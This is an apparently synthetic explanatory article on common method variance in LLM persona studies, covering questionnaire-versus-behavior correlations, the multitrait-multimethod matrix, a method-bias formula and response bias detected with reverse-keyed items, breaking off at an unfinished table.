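# Shared method variance when one language model both plays and scores a persona

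## How persona studies measure traits and behavior

In a persona study, researchers tell a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more of it, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude) to play a character, called the persona. The text that describes the character to the model is the persona prompt. The model first answers a personality questionnaire as the persona, and the resulting score is called the self-report. The persona then does a task or has a conversation, and a behavior score summarizes what it did. Researchers correlate the two scores across personas to find out whether the questionnaire predicts behavior.

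Questionnaires appeal to researchers mostly because they are quick. If a few dozen rating items could predict how a customer service bot will treat an angry customer, its developer could skip much of the slow behavioral testing. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, give roughly this reason for studying self-reports, and add that the scores are useful only if they predict behavior. The methods come from personality psychology. A language model can fill in the questionnaire, perform the task and then grade the performance, which a human participant seldom does.

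### One shopkeeper, from prompt to correlation

The prompt for Marta, an invented persona, reads: "You are Marta. You own a small hardware shop. You are very agreeable, very cooperative and very altruistic." The wording imitates *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023), whose procedure is something of a template for the field. The researchers collected 104 trait adjectives and added qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" to set each trait at up to nine levels.

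As a technical term, "agreeable" refers to one of the Big Five, the five broad dimensions psychologists most often use to describe personality. Agreeable people are trusting, altruistic, modest and warm. The other four dimensions are extraversion (sociable, assertive, talkative), conscientiousness (orderly, dutiful, self-disciplined), neuroticism (prone to anxiety, anger and low mood) and openness (imaginative, curious, fond of variety). One common questionnaire, the BFI-2, has 60 statements, 12 for each trait. According to *Variation in social media sensitivity across people and contexts*, respondents rate each statement on a five-point scale of agreement, known as a Likert scale, and each trait score is the average of its 12 ratings.

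The model, playing the persona Marta, reads statements like "I value cooperation over competition" and rates each one from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). Some statements, such as "I start quarrels," describe low agreeableness, so the researchers reverse those answers before averaging, counting a 1 as a 5. If Marta's 12 answers then add up to 57, her self-reported agreeableness is 4.75.

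The researchers then measure behavior. A customer wants money off a 100-dollar drill, and Marta, played by the same model, concedes 13 dollars, which is her behavior score. Real studies tend to borrow their tasks from psychology laboratories. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) adapted a gambling task in which the player decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, weighing the rewards of good cards against the penalties of bad ones. It also adapted a conformity test in which the model resolves a moral dilemma alone, then sees it again with a user's contrary opinion, and the score records whether the model switches. A simple rule can score tasks like these, but it can't score whether Marta was kind to the customer. A person or an LLM judge (a language model that rates the outputs of a language model) would have to read the conversation and rate it.

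Marta contributes one pair of numbers, 4.75 and 13, and one pair cannot correlate with anything. The researchers therefore repeat the procedure with other shopkeepers, from "extremely disagreeable" upward, and compute Pearson's correlation coefficient:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x is a shopkeeper's self-report, y is the discount, and the barred letters are the averages over all shopkeepers. The coefficient ranges from −1 to +1. It is positive when shopkeepers who score above average on one measure tend to score above average on the other, and near zero when there is no straight-line relation. Its square is the share of the variance in one measure that a straight-line prediction from the other explains.

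### Who answers, who acts and who scores

A persona study has three roles to fill. The respondent answers the questionnaire, the enactor performs the behavior, and the scorer turns the behavior into a number. In Marta's case one model was both respondent and enactor, and the scorer was a rule that read off the dollars. Other arrangements are possible:

| Respondent | Enactor | Scorer | Example | Does one model shape both scores? |
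|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Model A | Model A | A answers as Marta, haggles as Marta, and rates Marta's kindness | Yes, by acting and by rating |
| Model A | Model A | Rule, person or Model B | A answers and haggles; a rule counts the dollars | Yes, by acting |
| Model A | Model B | Model A | A answers as Marta, then rates a conversation in which B played her | Yes, by rating |
| Model A | Model B | Model B | A answers; B haggles as Marta and rates its own performance | No |
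| Model A | Model B | Rule, person or Model C | A answers; B haggles; a person rates the conversation | No |

A correlation between a trait score and a behavior score is same-source if one model produced both scores, and different-source if different models or people produced them, even if they all worked from the same persona prompt.

Responses from the same model version come from one source, even when they are collected in separate conversations. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that they share the same network parameters and training history. A model that answers questions as Marta in one chat and haggles as Marta in a new one cannot see its earlier answers, but it is still the same model, much as a participant who returns to the laboratory a week later is the same person.

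Han and colleagues measured both how each model described itself and how it behaved, using task scores that need no rater for the behavior. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) also measured both, but checked the self-descriptions against three kinds of evidence about behavior: human ratings, ratings from LLM judges, and measures that involve no rater.

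### Reliability and validity

Psychologists judge a test score by its reliability and validity. Reliability is consistency, for example whether answers to the 12 agreeableness items are consistent with one another (usually measured with Cronbach's alpha) or whether giving the test again produces the same result. Validity is whether the score reflects what it is supposed to reflect, and several kinds of evidence bear on it. A test has convergent validity if it correlates strongly with other measures of the same trait, and discriminant validity if it correlates much less with measures of different traits. It has criterion validity if it relates as expected to an outcome it should predict, called the criterion, which in Marta's case is the discount.

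Serapio-García and colleagues applied all of these standards to 18 models. They combined 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer options, which made 1,250 simulated respondents per model. Each respondent completed a 300-item and a 44-item Big Five questionnaire. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated at .90 on average. This was .48 higher than the typical correlation between different traits, which was therefore about .42 and not negligible. For Meta's Llama 2 70B without instruction tuning (the training stage that teaches a model to follow requests), the same-trait correlation was .00.

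The 11 further tests used to assess criterion validity were also questionnaires. For example, openness correlated between .59 and .84 with scales on which the larger instruction-tuned models rated their own creativity, without having to create anything. This is an accepted use of the term, since a criterion can be another test score, but the same model answered both questionnaires and never had to act out the traits it reported. A separate experiment tested whether personality prompts changed the social media posts that models wrote.

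High reliability is weaker evidence when a model answers a questionnaire than when a person does. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of 37 models answering work surveys in place of people, found that Cronbach's alpha exceeded the human value in 79% of the combinations of model and subscale, and traced this to answers that vary too little. On one questionnaire, the median model's answers to an item had only 55% of the human spread. Lin (2025) adds in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* that very consistent answers can mean the model is composing a coherent story about a character instead of responding to each item.

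### The human benchmark

In people, a broad trait score correlates with a single specific behavior at roughly .20. Kocielnik and colleagues say that such correlations rarely exceed this figure, citing Walter Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment* and a later paper on effect sizes. The figure is a rule of thumb. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, from a personality textbook, attributes a higher ceiling of .30, or at most .40, to Mischel and a later author, and notes that defenders of traits consider even that too low.

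For agreeableness, there is better evidence than a rule of thumb, and it suggests a lower correlation. In *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) pooled 770 studies of people playing economic games for money or points. After correction for unreliable measurement, Big Five agreeableness correlated between .07 and .16 with generous or cooperative play, depending on the game. The closest match to Marta's situation is probably the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The paper gives haggling over a price as a real-life example. In this game, agreeableness correlated at .08 with the generosity of the proposals.

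A correlation of .20 means that the trait accounts for 4% of the variance in the behavior. The share is small partly because single acts are hard to predict from anything as general as a trait. Thielmann and colleagues report that even people's behavior in one game correlates only about .40 with their behavior in another. *How Stable, Really?* summarizes studies that sampled people's behavior many times a day. These found that trait scores predicted a person's overall level of behavior, but the typical person still passed through most levels of most states. Traits also predict outcomes that build up over years better than they predict single acts. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites long-term studies in which the Big Five predicted mortality, divorce and career attainment.

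The other way to get a higher correlation is to ask a narrower question. People's stated intention to perform one particular behavior correlates at about .47 with their later behavior, according to the meta-analysis that Kocielnik and colleagues use as a benchmark. For the correlation between an agreeableness scale and a discount on a drill, the fair benchmark is .20 or less.

### Three units of analysis

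Persona studies compute correlations over three different kinds of case, but often describe the results with the same phrase, "self-reports predict behavior".

Some studies use personas played by one model as their cases. Kocielnik and colleagues gave each of their models 30 character descriptions at a fixed temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is). A positive correlation would mean that characters who describe themselves as more agreeable also act more agreeably.

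*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) assigned no personas and treated each model as a case. It compared 25 models on their agreement with questionnaire statements and on their behavior in scenarios derived from those statements. A positive correlation would mean that models that score higher on agreeableness in the questionnaire also tend to act more agreeably in the scenarios.

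The cases can also be repeated runs of one model under different settings. Han and colleagues collected 27 outputs per item from each model, using three system prompts (standing instructions that come before the conversation), three temperatures and three repetitions of each combination. The correlation across these runs measures whether a model acts more agreeably under the settings where it rates itself as more agreeable.

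The relationship between two variables within each person can differ from their relationship across people. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) gives a human example. Coffee might make every person more neurotic, yet people who drink a lot of it might be less neurotic than average, perhaps because worriers avoid it. The same can happen with shopkeepers. In this invented table, each cell contains an agreeableness self-report and a discount in dollars.

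| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Very disagreeable" shopkeeper | 1, $14 | 2, $9 | 3, $4 |
| No persona | 2, $16 | 3, $11 | 4, $6 |
| "Very agreeable" shopkeeper | 3, $18 | 4, $13 | 5, $8 |

Within any one model, a higher self-report goes with a bigger discount, and r is +1. Among the three models without a persona, a higher self-report goes with a smaller discount, and r is −1. Suppose the researchers also rerun Model B's agreeable shopkeeper four times at different temperatures and get self-reports and discounts of 3.9 and $12, 3.9 and $14, 4.1 and $12, and 4.1 and $14. Across those runs, r is 0. These results are consistent with one another. Model C may tend to give high numbers on rating scales, and its training may also have led it to offer smaller discounts, but neither tendency affects the difference between how it plays a warm shopkeeper and a surly one.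 Pooling all nine cells of the table gives r = −.39, which describes neither the relationship across personas nor the one across models.

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) found that scores on a standard Big Five inventory differed between people mostly because of the trait being measured, but differed between models mostly because of directional response bias, a tendency to answer toward one end of the scale regardless of the item's content.

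The unit of analysis also determines how much evidence a study has. Twelve models with 27 runs each produce 324 runs, but a claim about differences between models still rests on 12 cases. Lin calls the mistake of treating single responses as independent participants pseudoreplication, and compares it to counting one reader of 40 sentences as 40 readers. This mistake makes confidence intervals too narrow. Lin advises treating any comparison between fewer than about five models as a description of those models only.

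### When one model produces both scores

Suppose a study avoids all of these confusions. One model plays 30 shopkeepers, a rule counts the discounts, and agreeableness correlates with generosity at .60, three times the human benchmark. Personas may be more consistent than people, since a three-sentence prompt leaves much less room for mixed motives than a life does. But because the same model answered the questionnaire and set the discounts, some of the .60 could also be method variance, meaning differences in scores that come from how or by whom something was measured. A human result of that size would raise the same suspicion if one person had supplied both numbers. It is therefore unclear what a high correlation between questionnaire and behavior shows when one model produced both.

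## Common method variance in psychology

Psychologists ran into the same problem with human raters. In 1920 Edward Thorndike pointed to ratings of teachers in which intelligence correlated .63 with voice quality. He thought this was unreasonably high and blamed a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a person influences every rating. But as Campbell and Fiske (1959) observe in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Thorndike could only compare the figure with common sense. More intelligent teachers may really have better voices, and Campbell and Fiske worked out what evidence would settle such a question. Researchers still disagree about how much the problem matters in practice.

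### Method variance, method bias and contamination

Even a single score can contain method variance. Some people, for example, mark 4 or 5 on almost any rating scale. If a bank gives its tellers an agreeableness questionnaire, a teller with this habit will score higher than an equally agreeable colleague without it.

Method variance shared by two measures is called common method variance, and it may distort the correlation between them, as Spector and Brannick (2010) note in *Common Method Issues*. This distortion is called common method bias. If the bank also asks its tellers to rate their job satisfaction from 1 to 5, tellers who favor high numbers will tend to score high on both scales, so the two will correlate even if agreeable tellers are no happier than others. Psychologists disagree about how much distortion counts as "bias". Doty and Glick (1998), in *Common Methods Bias*, use the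 word for any gap between the observed and the true relationship. Bozionelos and Simmering (2022), in *Methodological Threat or Myth?*, reserve it for a gap large enough to mislead researchers. Here it has the broader meaning.

Common source bias is common method bias that arises when one person supplies both scores. *Common Method Bias* (Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of employees who rate both how supportive their boss is and how much they help others. An employee in a good mood may give higher ratings on both. The same problem arises without self-ratings when a manager rates an employee on both measures.

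Using two raters does not always remove the shared variance. Charles Lance, a panelist in *What is Method Variance and How Can We Cope With It?* (Brannick, Chan and colleagues, 2010), gives the example of two parents who report on their child. If the mother rates the child's temper and the father rates the child's anxiety, the ratings may still correlate partly because the parents have formed a joint opinion.

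Criterion contamination occurs when an outcome score reflects something other than the outcome, often something connected with the predictor. Suppose one bank manager scores job applicants in an interview, and another manager reads those scores before rating the new tellers' work a year later. Although different people gave the two scores, the interview scores predict the performance ratings partly because they influenced them. In a persona study, the same could happen if the scorer reads "very agreeable" in Marta's prompt before rating her kindness.

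*Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research* (Podsakoff, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2003) lists other things besides rating habits and moods that one person can bring to two measures. They include the wish to appear consistent from one answer to the next, and implicit theories, which are beliefs about which traits and behaviors go together. An employee who believes that charismatic leaders are effective may rate a charismatic boss as effective without having seen any results. The list also includes social desirability, the tendency to give answers that look good. In one older study that the 2024 review cites, judges' ratings of how desirable a questionnaire statement sounded correlated .87 with how likely people were to endorse it.

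### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske treat every test as a "trait-method unit". People answering an agreeableness questionnaire respond to its content, but also to features that a questionnaire on any subject might have, such as five boxes running from "disagree" to "agree". If scores on two questionnaires correlate highly, either the traits are related or the shared format is responsible, and researchers cannot tell which from the correlation alone. To separate the two explanations, they need to measure at least two traits by at least two methods.

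The same reasoning led Campbell and Fiske to treat reliability and validity as regions of one continuum. They defined reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts that use methods as different as possible. By this standard, giving the same model the same questionnaire in a second chat tests reliability rather than validity, however closely the answers agree.

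A multitrait-multimethod matrix lists the correlations among all the trait-method units in a study. In this invented example, a researcher measures three traits in several hundred human shopkeepers. Each shopkeeper fills in a questionnaire, and an assistant who works in the same shop rates the shopkeeper.

| | Self: agreeable | Self: conscientious | Self: extraverted | Assistant: agreeable | Assistant: conscientious | Assistant: extraverted |
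|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self: agreeable | (.74) | | | | | |
| Self: conscientious | .54 | (.74) | | | | |
| Self: extraverted | .35 | .25 | (.74) | | | |
| Assistant: agreeable | **.49** | .29 | .10 | (.74) | | |
| Assistant: conscientious | .29 | **.49** | .00 | .54 | (.74) | |
| Assistant: extraverted | .10 | .00 | **.49** | .35 | .25 | (.74) |

The values in parentheses are reliabilities. The bold values, which Campbell and Fiske call the validity diagonal, are correlations between two measures of the same trait by different methods. Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

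1. The bold values should be clearly above zero and large enough to justify going on. At .49, these are. This is the evidence for convergent validity, and the remaining requirements concern discriminant validity.
2. Each bold value should be higher than the correlations in its row and column that share neither trait nor method. The highest of those is .29, so all three traits pass. Campbell and Fiske note that this sounds too obvious to need stating, yet published data often fail it.
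3. Each bold value should be higher than the correlations between that trait and other traits measured by the same method. Extraversion passes, with .49 against .35 and .25. Agreeableness and conscientiousness fail, because self-ratings of the two correlate at .54. A shopkeeper's self-rated agreeableness is more closely related to their self-rated conscientiousness than to their agreeableness as the assistant sees it.
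4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern throughout the matrix. Agreeableness and conscientiousness always have the highest correlation, and conscientiousness and extraversion the lowest, so the matrix passes.

Method variance is visible in the difference between two traits' correlation within one method and their correlation across methods. Agreeableness and conscientiousness correlate at .54 when one person rates both and at .29 when a different person rates each. The correlations are .35 and .10 for agreeableness and extraversion, and .25 and .00 for conscientiousness and extraversion. The difference is .25 for each pair. Conscientiousness and extraversion are unrelated across raters but look modestly related when one person rates both. The comparison is fair only if the measures are about equally reliable.

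It also works best when the methods are independent. If the assistants have often heard the shopkeepers describe themselves, all nine cross-method correlations will rise, including the bold ones. A researcher can still check whether the bold values exceed the values around them, but can no longer treat .49 as agreement between independent methods. Campbell and Fiske suspected that this relative validity was the most anyone could hope for in practice.

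Most of the published matrices they collected were worse than this invented one. In data from 1934, classmates rated schoolchildren on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and a word-association test measured the same four traits. The classmates' ratings of different traits correlated between .63 and .78, not far below the reliabilities of those ratings. The correlation between the rating and the test score for the same trait was never above .16.

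A 1957 study of attitudes to authority is closer to the problem in persona research. In interviews, people's attitudes to their father and to their boss correlated at .64. The researchers also had the same people describe both figures on a checklist of traits. When they paired the interview score for one figure with the checklist score for the other, the correlations were .19 and .08. The two measures of attitude to the boss did not agree with each other (−.10). Campbell and Fiske remark that the .64 alone might have seemed to confirm the hypothesis of a general attitude to authority. Persona studies usually report a same-source correlation without any cross-method correlations to compare it with.

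### What a shared method does to a correlation

A simple model shows how far a shared method can move a correlation. Lance derives a version of it in the panel discussion. Each score is a weighted sum of a trait, a method and random error:

X = λx·Tx + μx·M + ex

Y = λy·Ty + μy·M + ey

X could be a questionnaire score and Y a behavior score. Tx and Ty are the traits or tendencies the researcher wants to measure, and M is whatever the two measurements share, such as a habit of giving high numbers. The weight λ (lambda) is how strongly a score reflects its trait, and μ (mu) is how strongly it reflects the method. All scores, traits and methods are standardized to mean 0 and variance 1, so the correlation between X and Y is the average of their product.

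Multiplying the two sums produces nine terms. If the method is unrelated to the traits, and the errors are unrelated to everything else, seven of the nine average out to zero. The product of the two traits averages to their true correlation, ρ (rho), and M times itself averages to 1. What remains is:

r = λx·λy·ρ + μx·μy

If a second, unrelated method produces Y, the last term is zero and r = λx·λy·ρ. If the two methods are related, like the two parents, the last term shrinks in proportion to the correlation between the methods.

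If every trait weight λ is .7 and every method weight μ is .5, squaring the weights gives the shares of variance, so each score is 49% trait, 25% method and 26% random error. When two traits have a true correlation of .20, their scores correlate at about .35 (.49 × .20 + .25) if they share a method and about .10 (.49 × .20) if they use separate methods.

| True correlation | Observed, shared method | Observed, separate methods |
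|---|---|---|
| .00 | .25 | .00 |
| .20 | .35 | .10 |
| .49 | .49 | .24 |
| .60 | .54 | .29 |
| 1.00 | .74 | .49 |

(These weights also generated the shopkeeper matrix, with true correlations of .60, .20 and 0.)

A shared method can therefore inflate a weak correlation while a strong one still comes out below its true value. The method adds a fixed .25, and imperfect measurement of the traits cuts the true correlation roughly in half. With these weights, the observed correlation is too high when the true correlation is below .49 and too low when it is above .49.

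Separating the methods does not recover the true correlation either. When the true correlation is .20, the researcher sees .35 with one source and .10 with two. A large drop after a change of source suggests shared method variance, but the lower figure is not necessarily correct.

Under this model, a researcher who has only the .60 from the 30 shopkeepers cannot tell whether the true correlation is high or low. With weights of .7 and .5, an observed .60 implies a true correlation of about .71, so the study would have understated the link between self-report and behavior. But if each score were half trait and half method, with no random error, the same .60 would imply a true correlation of .20.

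The formula's most fragile assumption is that method and trait are independent. An agreeable person may also be more inclined to agree with statements, or more anxious to please the researcher. If the method correlates .30 with both traits, two of the terms that had averaged to zero together add about .21, and a true correlation of .20 appears as .56 instead of .35. In persona studies, one reason to doubt independence is that the prompt that makes Marta agreeable may also change how the model uses a rating scale.

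The formula also assumes that the method adds to a score without interacting with the trait. The two would interact if, for example, the wish to look good distorted disagreeable people's answers more than agreeable people's. Another assumption is that a single shared method pushes both scores in the same direction. If yes-saying raises one score and lowers the other, μx·μy is negative and the shared method hides part of a positive relationship. Several such influences can also operate at once. In a simulation cited in the 2024 review, assuming one method factor when there were several sometimes gave worse answers than ignoring method altogether.

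### Estimates from human data

Researchers have estimated the shares of variance due to trait, method and error by reanalyzing published multitrait-multimethod matrices. They usually use confirmatory factor analysis, which estimates weights much like λ and μ by finding the values that best reproduce the correlations in a matrix.

In 1987, Cote and Buckley analyzed 70 matrices from psychology, sociology, education, marketing and other business fields. They attributed 26% of the variance in a typical measure to method, according to Podsakoff and colleagues' 2003 review. The share ranged from 22.5% for job performance to 41% for attitudes, with personality at about 25%. Doty and Glick analyzed every matrix that six social science journals had published over 12 years. They attributed 46% of the variance to the constructs (what the measures were meant to capture) and 32% to method. They also estimated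 that common method variance biased the observed relationships by 26%, which they called a cause for concern, though not enough to invalidate many findings.

The 2024 review covers seven such analyses, with estimates of method variance between 18% and 32%. On average, 41% of the variance is trait, 24% is method and 33% is error. The weights in the worked example therefore slightly overstate the trait's share and are about right for the method's.

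The closest human counterpart to a persona study is a correlation between a personality measure and a measure of job performance or satisfaction. With Cote and Buckley's variance shares in the formula, a true correlation of .20 would appear as about .32 if typical measures of the two fully shared a method, and about .09 if their methods were unrelated. Most pairs of real methods fall between these extremes. The 2003 review uses the average correlation between methods in Cote and Buckley's data, which was .44 for this combination. At that value, two unrelated constructs appear to correlate at .10, and two perfectly correlated ones at only .53.

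A more direct approach is to compare the correlation between two variables when both are measured from the same source with the correlation when each is measured from a different source. The 2003 review summarizes several such comparisons from organizational research. On average, one variable explained about 35% of the variance in the other when common method variance was present and about 11% when researchers had controlled for it. The square roots of these figures give very rough correlations of .59 and .33.

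The 2024 review contains a much larger comparison, based on 233 correlations from 59 meta-analyses. Podsakoff and colleagues divided each same-source correlation by the different-source correlation for the same two variables. They also divided correlations between measurements taken at the same time by those between measurements taken at different times, using 236 correlations from 33 meta-analyses. They call the results "percentage of inflation", but a value of 165% means 1.65 times as large, an increase of 65%. Parentheses here show the range from the 20th to the 80th percentile.

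| Predictor and outcome | Example | Same source ÷ different source | Same time ÷ different time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | Agreeableness and creativity | 1.65 (1.09 to 2.18) | 1.21 |
| Positive and negative | Conscientiousness and counterproductive behavior | 1.98 (0.78 to 2.81) | 0.94 |
| Both negative | Burnout and negative mood | 1.61 (1.43 to 1.81) | 1.44 |
| Negative and positive | Neuroticism and job performance | 2.51 (1.01 to 3.48) | 1.22 |

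Changing the source lowered correlations more than waiting between measurements did. This is a concern for persona studies whose only safeguard is starting a new chat, which is equivalent to waiting. The ranges are wide, and for some pairs of variables the same-source correlation was smaller than the different-source one.

Marta's agreeableness and her discounts would count as a pair of positive variables. If persona studies behaved like the average human study, a same-source correlation of .60 would fall to about .36 with a second source. That is still well above the human benchmark of .20 for a trait and a single behavior, so method bias of the size usual in human studies would not explain the whole difference between .60 and .20.

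### The dispute over how much it matters

The best-known sceptic is Paul Spector, who has argued since the 1980s that psychologists are too quick to attribute results to measurement method. Spector (1987), in *Method Variance as an Artifact in Self-Reported Affect and Perceptions at Work*, examined multitrait-multimethod data on work attitudes, studies of social desirability and yes-saying, and comparisons of self-reported absences with official records. He found little sign that method biased the results. Williams, Cote and Buckley (1989), in *Lack of Method Variance in Self-Reported Affect and Perceptions at Work*, replied that his analysis was too weak to detect such a bias. They applied confirmatory factor analysis to Spector's data and attributed about 25% of the variance to method.

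In *Method Variance in Organizational Research: Truth or Urban Legend?*, Spector (2006) proposed dropping the term "common method variance". Spector explains in the panel discussion that if answering a questionnaire were enough to make answers correlate, all self-reported variables would correlate, and many do not. Spector accepts that mood or social desirability can bias particular measures, but argues that these biases depend on the combination of method and subject matter, and that blaming "method variance" in general discourages researchers from asking which bias is at work.

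The near-zero correlations are good evidence against a method effect that is equally strong in every measure, but weaker evidence about any one pair of measures. With the weights in the worked example, a shared method would turn a true correlation of −.51 into an observed correlation of zero. Spector's opponents do not claim that the effect is uniform, and Podsakoff and colleagues stress in 2024 that the same method can affect different measures to different degrees. Some of this disagreement is about terminology. Spector's advice applies well to persona studies, where the fact that the same model produced both scores is only a reason to look for the particular habit or cue that could have affected both.

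Other objections concern the estimates themselves. Some of the variance that a factor analysis attributes to method may reflect real differences. Lance argues in the panel discussion that when a manager and a colleague rate the same employee differently, each may have a valid view of a different part of the employee's work. If so, some of the 24% is not error. The comparisons of same-source and different-source correlations have a similar weakness, because the second source may be less accurate. David Chan, another panelist, points out that outsiders often have to guess at a person's perceptions from behavior they may not have seen. A correlation will then fall when the source changes, even if the original contained no bias. Both objections are reasons to think that the published figures are too high, by an unknown amount.

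Bozionelos and Simmering's recent case for scepticism about common method bias rests on a review of 1,710 studies published over ten years in six journals in and around human resource management. Many of the researchers had run statistical tests for the bias after collecting their data, and they rarely found any. Podsakoff and colleagues replied in 2024 that the popular tests are poor at detecting it. The most common one, Harman's single-factor test, indicates bias only if a single factor accounts for more than half of the variance in all the questionnaire items. In a simulation they cite, another popular test was right only 41% of the time about whether method variance was present. If the tests are this unreliable, even many negative results are weak evidence that the bias is rare.

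The argument most relevant to persona studies is that random measurement error lowers correlations by almost as much as a shared method inflates them. Lance, Dawson and colleagues (2010) found this in *Method Effects, Measurement Error, and Substantive Conclusions*, where they reanalyzed matrices from organizational research and attributed 18% of the variance to method, less than earlier reviews had. In an earlier study of life satisfaction ratings, Lance and a colleague found an average observed correlation of .30 between different kinds of satisfaction, and estimated it at .29 after correcting for both effects.

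*Common Methods Variance Detection in Business Research* (Fuller, Simmering and colleagues, 2016) found even less cause for concern, using simulated data with known amounts of method variance. Bozionelos and Simmering report that, with scales of typical reliability, correlations became inflated only when method accounted for more than 60% of the total variance, which is more than any review has found. But this threshold is hard to reconcile with the formula when the traits are unrelated. In that case, a shared method that supplies 25% of the variance in each of two scores makes them correlate at .25, which would be statistically significant in a sample of 100 people.

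Inflation from a shared method does offset attenuation, as Lance and colleagues describe, but the size of the offset depends on the true correlation. Their matrices averaged 40% trait variance and 18% method variance. With those shares and a fully shared method, the two effects cancel out at a true correlation of .30. A true correlation of .60 would appear as .42, while one of .20 would appear as .26 and one of zero as .18. The averages are therefore least reassuring for small correlations, and in people the correlation between a broad trait and a single act is usually small.

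The offset also depends on random error, and a language model may produce less of it than people do. The audit of 37 models found that models' answers to questionnaires are often more consistent with one another than human answers are. If the behavior scores are equally steady, most of the variance that does not come from the trait must be systematic, and it may well come from a method that both scores share. In the limiting case worked out earlier, each score is half trait and half method, and a true correlation of .20 appears as .60.

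## Response habits that carry over from questionnaires to tasks

The simplest habit that could affect both measurements is a tendency to answer in one direction. Suppose a model tends to give high numbers on rating scales and to pick option B over option A. It will give a high rating to "I enjoy taking risks", and if option B is the riskier of two lotteries, it will probably pick that too. A researcher would see a risk-loving model whose conduct matches its self-description, although neither answer depended on what the question was about.

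### Telling a trait from a habit

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff measure this habit, which they call response bias, with the help of reverse-keyed items, which describe a low level of the trait, as "I start quarrels" does for agreeableness. Items that describe a high level are forward-keyed. They treat each raw answer as a sum:

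response = m + k(θ − m) + b + e

The midpoint of the scale is m, which is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The respondent's level of the trait is θ, and the keying k is +1 for forward items and −1 for reverse items. The response bias b is positive if the respondent leans toward high numbers and negative if they lean toward low numbers. Random error is e.

Averaging over many items removes most of the error. A respondent's mean answer is then F = θ + b on the forward items and R = 2m − θ + b on the reverse items, before any recoding. A stronger trait raises F and lowers R, whereas a stronger bias raises both. Across respondents, the covariance of the two means is therefore

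Cov(F, R) = Cov(θ + b, −θ + b) = Var(b) − Var(θ)

The sign of the covariance between F and R shows whether trait or bias varies more across respondents. It is negative if they differ mainly in the trait, because those with high F then have low R, and positive if they differ mainly in bias. When trait and bias are also unrelated to each other, bias's share of their combined variance is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between F and R.

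Four invented models answer a risk-taking questionnaire:

| Model | Trait (θ) | Bias (b) | Mean on forward items (F) | Mean on reverse items (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2.5 | −1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| X | 3.5 | −1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Y | 2.5 | +1 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Z | 3.5 | +1 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

The variance of the bias is 1 and that of the trait is .25, so the covariance is .75. The correlation is .60, which means bias accounts for 80% of the variance. A researcher who used only the forward items would score Model Z at 4.5 and call it a risk-taker. With only the reverse items, recoded, the same model would score 2.5 and look slightly cautious.

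### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five inventory to 56 models and compared the results with archived answers from 20,993 people. Ten models were proprietary, and the other 46 were open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The study counted each model as one respondent, gave it no persona and presented every item in a new chat.

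The correlation between forward and reverse means ran from −.69 (agreeableness) to −.82 (neuroticism) among people, and from +.61 (agreeableness) to +.81 (extraversion) among models. By the formula above, bias accounts for 9% to 16% of the variance between people and 81% to 90% of the variance between models. Leaving out the five models that gave every item the same number only lowered the models' correlations to between +.55 and +.74. Dropping the reverse items that contained a negation changed no correlation by more than .08, so trouble with negation doesn't explain the result either.

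These percentages describe differences between respondents, so a high percentage can mean that biases are large or that the models barely differ in the trait. Both seem to have contributed. The models clustered near the midpoint of every trait, perhaps because their developers train them to behave similarly. The proprietary models were less biased than the open-weight ones. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Among the open-weight models, the strength of the bias correlated only weakly with parameter count (on a log scale), with correlations between −.14 and −.25, none of them statistically significant.

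The study also covered 24 instruments for measuring attitudes to risk, including lottery choices and other behavioral tasks. If bias drives the answers, items should agree with one another on a one-directional instrument but not on a balanced one, and the results matched this prediction almost exactly. Across all 29 instruments (the five Big Five scales and the 24 risk measures), the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −.95 with the average correlation between items, compared with −.41 in people. Cronbach's alpha was .85 to .96 on instruments with few or no reverse items, which most psychologists would take as good reliability. On balanced instruments it was around zero or negative, with a low of −.52 on one behavioral task. The researchers tried ten ways of presenting the items, and the pattern held in all of them.

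As with Model Z, a researcher could manufacture a profile by choosing the items. Meyer and colleagues scored every model once from forward items and once from reverse items, and the two sets gave substantially different profiles even for Claude Opus and GPT-5.4. Their index of average bias was .09 for the average human and between .15 and .99 for the models. This comparison makes people look slightly less biased than they are, because averaging over many respondents cancels biases that point in opposite directions. The variance shares don't have this problem, since they come from individual respondents.

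### How a habit can link a questionnaire to a lottery

Suppose each of the four invented models makes ten lottery choices. Without any bias, W and Z would take the risky option six times, and X and Y would take it four times. This preference for risk is unrelated to the trait on the questionnaire. But W and X also have a habit of avoiding option B, so they choose it two fewer times in ten than they otherwise would. Y and Z have a habit of favoring it, so they choose it two more times.

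| Model | Questionnaire, all items forward | Risky choices, B always risky | Questionnaire, half the items reversed | Risky choices, B risky half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
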